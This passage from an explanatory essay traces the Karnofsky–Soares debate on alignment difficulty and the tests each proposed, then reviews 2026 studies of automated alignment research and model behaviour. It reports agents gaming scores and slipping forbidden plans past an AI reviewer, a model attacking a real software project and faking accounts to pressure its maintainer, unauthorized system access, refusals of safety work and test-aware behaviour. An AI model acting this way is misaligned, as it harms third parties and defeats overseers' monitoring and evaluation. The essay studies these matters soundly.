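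The discussion changed Karnofsky's mind somewhat. He had not previously understood this line of thinking, and he found it much more reasonable than the arguments from coherence theorems that had played a similar role in his thinking. According to those theorems, roughly, an agent whose choices do not fit any single utility function can be led into losses it could have avoided, and some writers infer from this that capable AI will be a relentless maximizer. Karnofsky now saw a plausible way that alignment could be extremely hard even when the training looks harmless. He was not sure that his estimate of the chance of doom had changed, because he had expected to encounter an argument of about this quality at some point.

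### Many ways to fail

Soares was more pessimistic overall than his 85% on this one claim suggests. He said his "nines on doom" (probabilities such as 99%) came from "doom being disjunctive". He saw many separate ways for things to go wrong, any one of which would be enough, and the difficulty he discussed with Karnofsky was only one of them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity faces five independent obstacles, each 60% likely to be fatal. The chance of getting past all five is 0.4^5, or about 1%. Failure is therefore about 99% likely, even though each obstacle alone is only 60% likely to be fatal. Removing one obstacle would lower the chance of failure only to about 97%. This is why Soares could have lost the whole argument with Karnofsky and remained almost as pessimistic.

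The result depends heavily on the obstacles being independent. Suppose instead that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each obstacle is 90% likely to be fatal if alignment is hard and 30% likely if it is easy. Each obstacle is still 60% likely to be fatal overall, but the chance of getting past all five rises to about 8%, nearly all of it from the easy case. If the obstacles were so closely linked that either all or none were fatal, the chance of failure would be just 60%.

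There are good reasons to expect some correlation. Several of the obstacles probably depend on the same facts about how neural networks generalize, and getting past one could help with the rest. Karnofsky made the second point in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that humanity would face a series of risks, and that solving one would not solve the others. Karnofsky answered in part that cooperative AI systems of roughly human ability could help people deal with the later risks.

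Karnofsky's position also looks weaker when the arguments against it are considered together. In "Success without dignity" he listed three common arguments for thinking the situation hopeless and gave each less than a 50% chance of being right. But if three arguments were independent and each 40% likely to be right, the chance that at least one was right would be 78%.

### Karnofsky's later views

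The title "Success without dignity" plays on Yudkowsky's phrase "Death with dignity", which was about putting up a good fight even if humanity is doomed. Karnofsky argued that people might put up a terrible fight and survive anyway. He thought the chance of avoiding an AI takeover was "nontrivial", which he defined as more than 10%, even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and had no surprising breakthroughs. One reason was that the best models of early 2023 had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, though he guessed that this would change for the worse.

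By 2025 Karnofsky was more hopeful, though he thought society was handling AI about as badly as possible. 80,000 Hours summarized his odds of a good outcome as roughly 50/50 even if people stayed reckless. His earlier figure was a lower limit and covered only AI takeover, so the two are not directly comparable.

In the interview, Karnofsky distinguished an AI that is merely misaligned from one that also seeks power. He thought it was clear that AI systems were misaligned, since they often cheated on coding tasks and made the results look successful. But he had not seen them set up copies of themselves that nobody could shut down, or move money into their own accounts. He thought reports of models resisting shutdown were hard to interpret. He also did not think models were hiding ambitions for power, because they were still too unreliable to conceal the evidence.

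Karnofsky found a different argument for danger more compelling than Soares's. He had expected companies to give an AI a long time to work on an open-ended task, such as making money by any means, and then reward it for the result. Instead, companies had got further than he expected by training on short tasks with easily checked results. He compared natural selection, which in effect gave humans 80 years to succeed however they could, with a whole career as a software engineer. The engineer may have learned to cheat a little and play office politics, but probably not to take over the world. AI systems trained mostly on coding and research might therefore become able to automate AI research before anyone trained them on the more dangerous open-ended tasks.

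In 2023, Karnofsky argued mainly that research does not require much reflection or ambition, but in 2025 he argued that companies were not training AI systems in ways that would reward ambition. The newer argument has the advantage of being based on what companies actually do, but their practices could change. Karnofsky expected the tasks to get longer, perhaps lasting days, and said he was not confident that the pattern would hold.

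Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought it increasingly unlikely that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned agent. But he warned that enough outcome-based training on long tasks that involve influencing the world "will select for misaligned agents", because such tasks reward CIS. If both men are right, the risk of misalignment depends heavily on how long and open-ended the training tasks become.

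In the interview, Karnofsky recalled Soares arguing that an AI either would never reach human-level intelligence or would have to become power-seeking to get there. Karnofsky thought this now looked much less likely. But he also said "I didn't understand where he was coming from" and was not sure he was describing the argument correctly. His version was broader than the one Soares had approved in 2023, which concerned needle-moving research rather than intelligence in general. The interview is therefore good evidence of Karnofsky's view of AI training, but not of what Soares argued.

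By then Karnofsky also had a large financial interest in Anthropic. He had joined the company that year, and his wife is its president and a co-founder. Wiblin put the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars, possibly hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern about bias "totally legitimate" and told listeners to judge his arguments rather than trust him. His relative hopefulness predated the job but not the family's stake, since his wife helped found Anthropic in 2021.

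The interview seems to be the last time Karnofsky publicly discussed Soares's argument at any length. In 2026 he wrote mainly about company policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, he led development of the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to put protections in place while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. In his own post about the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people.

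## What would have changed their minds, and has it happened?

Near the end of *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky proposed two tests, one that should move Soares toward Karnofsky's view and one that should move Karnofsky toward Soares's. Both depend on whether AI systems turn out to do alignment research that makes significant progress. Soares approved of stating the tests explicitly but was less hopeful that they would give a clear answer.

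### The tests

Karnofsky thought Soares should update if AI systems did "some really useful alignment-related research" despite some combination of three circumstances:

- Developers still train the systems much as they did in early 2023, by having a model predict text and then adding some reinforcement learning from human ratings. The methods can have changed, but not by much more than they did between the original GPT-3 and Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot of early 2023.
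- At least some of the systems still seem silly in important ways. They reason badly about fairly basic things, or show few signs of reflecting or of reconciling goals that conflict.
- "We're all still here."

Karnofsky wanted Soares to name the least impressive result that would change his mind. Until Soares did, Karnofsky suggested one that should clearly be enough. An AI, or an easily identified group of AIs, would have to be the top contributor to a paper about as impressive, compared with other papers of its time, as the 20th percentile of a list Karnofsky gave.

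The list mixes experiments with theory. It includes Redwood Research's study of how a language model completes one type of sentence, Anthropic's latest interpretability papers, the Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows), and several essays from the alignment forums, such as *Simulators* and *The Plan*. A paper at the 20th percentile would be better than only about a fifth of these.

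But to count, a paper would have to do more than resemble them. It would have to suggest that the AI could "truly wrestle with the alignment problem" and go beyond the current frontier, and it should not seem to come from a weird trick. Karnofsky claimed only that Soares should be surprised to see an AI write such a paper without becoming dangerous on the way, not that many such papers would be enough to save humanity.

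Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if this kind of work were noticeably missing while AI was thriving elsewhere. He would consider AI to be thriving if people used it heavily in research and engineering, and if an AI was fairly often the lead author of something, other than art, about as intellectually interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*.

Soares thought that part of the disagreement was about which research would show that an AI can make meaningful progress on alignment. People had often been hopeful about alignment work that he considered obviously hopeless. Karnofsky also saw that if he found the AI's papers impressive and Soares didn't, each would think that events had supported him, or at least hadn't counted against him.

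Karnofsky offered no test for POUDA-avoidance. He thought Soares expected the difficult part to show up only in "exotic" situations, so good behavior in ordinary ones would not settle the question.

### AI-led research outside alignment

By November 2026, AI systems had plausibly met the background condition of Karnofsky's test, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described two examples in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). One is a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their deterministic algorithm runs in linear time, meaning its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades.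 The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

The other example is VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, each with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Both results are at least as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*. Aaronson wrote in another post, on November 25, that using AI this way had become standard.

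Mathematics also bears on Soares's argument because his claim covered needle-moving scientific research in general, including alignment. An AI that solves a problem experts could not solve for decades has presumably had insights well beyond its training data, and these proofs did not lead to disaster. Soares could reply that the AI started from an exact question and could check its answer, so it never had to work out what it was really trying to do. That would be reasonable, but he would be conceding that some research full of new insights needs little of the reflection that worried him.

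### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic has tested automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and analyze alignment experiments with little human direction. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) had such agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

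The researchers scored each method by the "performance gap recovered". A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a strong model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, the same model trained by the teacher would score 0.75 if it were right 75% of the time, because it would have closed three-quarters of the gap.

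In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each agent received a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, but chose its own hypotheses and experiments and shared its findings with the others. Without different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

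Some agents succeeded with approaches the researchers had expected to fail. Most of the agents' ideas were simple, though the researchers called a few "alien". One of these scored 0.75. It trained the strong model on only half of the examples, chosen mainly because the weak teacher's labels for them fitted the strong model's existing internal representations.

The results did not always carry over to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. The researchers also tried one leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report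 that it scored only 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspected that their trial setup was too crude. They also noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up.

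### Ten failures and 28 people

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader job in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents proposed training methods, tried them, and checked the resulting models' scores on three to five public benchmarks for each failure.

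The best methods closed from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The methods also beat the original models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But unlike the agents, the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it. On deception, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, and the agents' best methods closed 85%. However, Anthropic says the best agent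 method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues took the results as evidence for a division of labor in which agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct contest.

A trial on a production model went better than the one in April. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same automated audit that produced these figures. The trial does not show that the model was nearly as safe in ways the audit didn't measure, or that the gains would last through further reinforcement learning.

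The researchers also used AI monitors to look for cheating in the agents' transcripts, and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the AI reviewer. One of these agents planned to copy the style of a benchmark and "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the methods reported in the researchers' results came from this cheating.

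This is a small example of what Soares meant by following the letter of a rule but not its spirit. It is much easier to deal with than the case he feared, because the agents wrote down what they were doing where a monitor could read it. The researchers warned that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might not write this down.

### Is research on a score needle-moving?

AI systems were arguably the top contributors to the methods in both studies, and nothing terrible happened. But people chose the problems and decided how to measure success. In April, the agents did not have to notice that weak-to-strong supervision was a useful stand-in for supervising superhuman AI, or invent a score for it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) draw almost the same distinction in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They treat work like that of Wen and colleagues as an early stage of automation,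 and a later stage as one where agents would themselves come up with ideas like weak-to-strong supervision and measures like the performance gap recovered.

The August agents also relied heavily on existing work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. That looks more like thorough engineering than a challenge to the field's paradigms, but the human ideas weren't revolutionary either. When Chen and colleagues had an AI judge rate novelty, the winning agent method for sycophancy scored 39 and the human ideas scored 36. Telling the agents to submit only novel methods raised their score to 64, but the resulting model did worse on the audit.

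It would be wrong to conclude that research with a measurable result can't be needle-moving. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

- In "number go up" work, they check whether a score improved.
- In "normal science", they also have to interpret experiments or check mathematics, and their record at this is good.
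- In "conceptual research", they have neither experiments nor formal methods to rely on, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and futurism.

These categories do not measure how much insight the work takes. Carlsmith points out that Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough but would not count as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. Much of Karnofsky's list is not conceptual in this sense either, although Carlsmith does count the report on eliciting latent knowledge. An AI could therefore pass the test with an excellent interpretability paper.

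Even Yudkowsky might accept an interpretability paper as evidence. He is generally pessimistic about people's ability to judge AI-written alignment research, but Carlsmith quotes him as making an exception for interpretability, where "you can actually see the results". An impressive interpretability result could reduce the disagreement over what counts as evidence.

Neither Anthropic study clearly meets the standard Karnofsky set for Soares. They show that agents can search well for solutions once people have defined the problem, but they don't cover the point where Alice's plan runs out and she has to decide what to do next. Karnofsky's own test requires that better AI-led work be missing from the whole field, which these studies cannot show. He did not say how long it would have to be missing.

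If such a gap did appear, Karnofsky's test would not distinguish Soares's explanation from others. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to give feedback. Developers can reward an AI for a correct proof much more easily than for a sound new theory of agency. AI might lag in alignment research because developers can't train it well for that work, even if the work requires no dangerous reflection.

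Carlsmith was cautiously optimistic that people could first automate the empirical research and use it to improve their methods for checking the rest. He also considered an objection he had discussed with Soares, that aligning a superintelligence requires understanding it extremely well and that experiments alone can't provide that understanding. Carlsmith agreed that deep understanding is necessary, but replied that engineers had learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly through research they could test.

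Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), are less reassured by this. They worry mainly about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what a test on today's models implies about a much more capable successor, and combining many results into one estimate of risk. A hundred reassuring experiments may provide little more evidence than one if they share the same mistaken assumption, and agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

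Training an agent on human approval could make this worse, since the remaining errors would be the ones people are least likely to catch. Other fields can usually correct their mistakes later, but a mistaken assessment here could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI. This danger differs from the one Soares described because it can arise even if the agents have no hidden aims. It also makes his doubt about the tests more serious, because people's positive impressions of an AI's alignment research prove less when the research depends more on judgments they make badly.

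### How recent models have behaved

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence about how models behave when asked to help with safety research. It found no confirmed case of sabotage by four leading models, though some of them often refused the work. That is mildly encouraging, but a test that went wrong is more revealing.

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Other models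 did this much less often. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI found.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). AISI says no real-world harm resulted, but attacking a stranger's software to win an exercise is still a fairly clear example of POUDA.

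AISI then tried to find out why the model had done it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

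The finding is some evidence against Karnofsky's hope that a little reinforcement learning could point a model at a concept of good behavior it already had. Mythos 5 apparently had the relevant concept, since it could describe the attack as harmful, but the concept did not reliably govern its actions. The invalid reasoning also resembles Soares's example of the pilot Paul Tibbets. The situation was not especially exotic by Soares's standards, since the model had not developed strange new values through reflection or found a way to conquer the world.

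Anthropic had reached a similar diagnosis in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security together with "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". It was also dealing with three other incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after someone misconfigured a test.

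None of this tests the thought experiment directly, because developers now use far more reinforcement learning than Karnofsky allowed, and much of that training rewards models for completing tasks rather than for imitating a person. Karnofsky and Soares had already agreed that rewarding results would teach a bastardized form of POUDA-avoidance, so a lapse by a model like Mythos 5 is roughly what both would have predicted. Such a lapse would count more heavily against Karnofsky if the model had learned mainly by imitation.

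The same change in training makes the Anthropic studies weaker evidence for Karnofsky's view. His test for Soares was whether models trained much as they were in 2023 could do useful research. A model trained heavily on results may well have picked up CIS, so its success cannot show that research is possible without CIS.

Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI ran the same kind of test, but they also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The difference matters to the argument between Karnofsky and Soares because a model would improve on this test whether it had learned to avoid POUDA in general or only when someone is watching.
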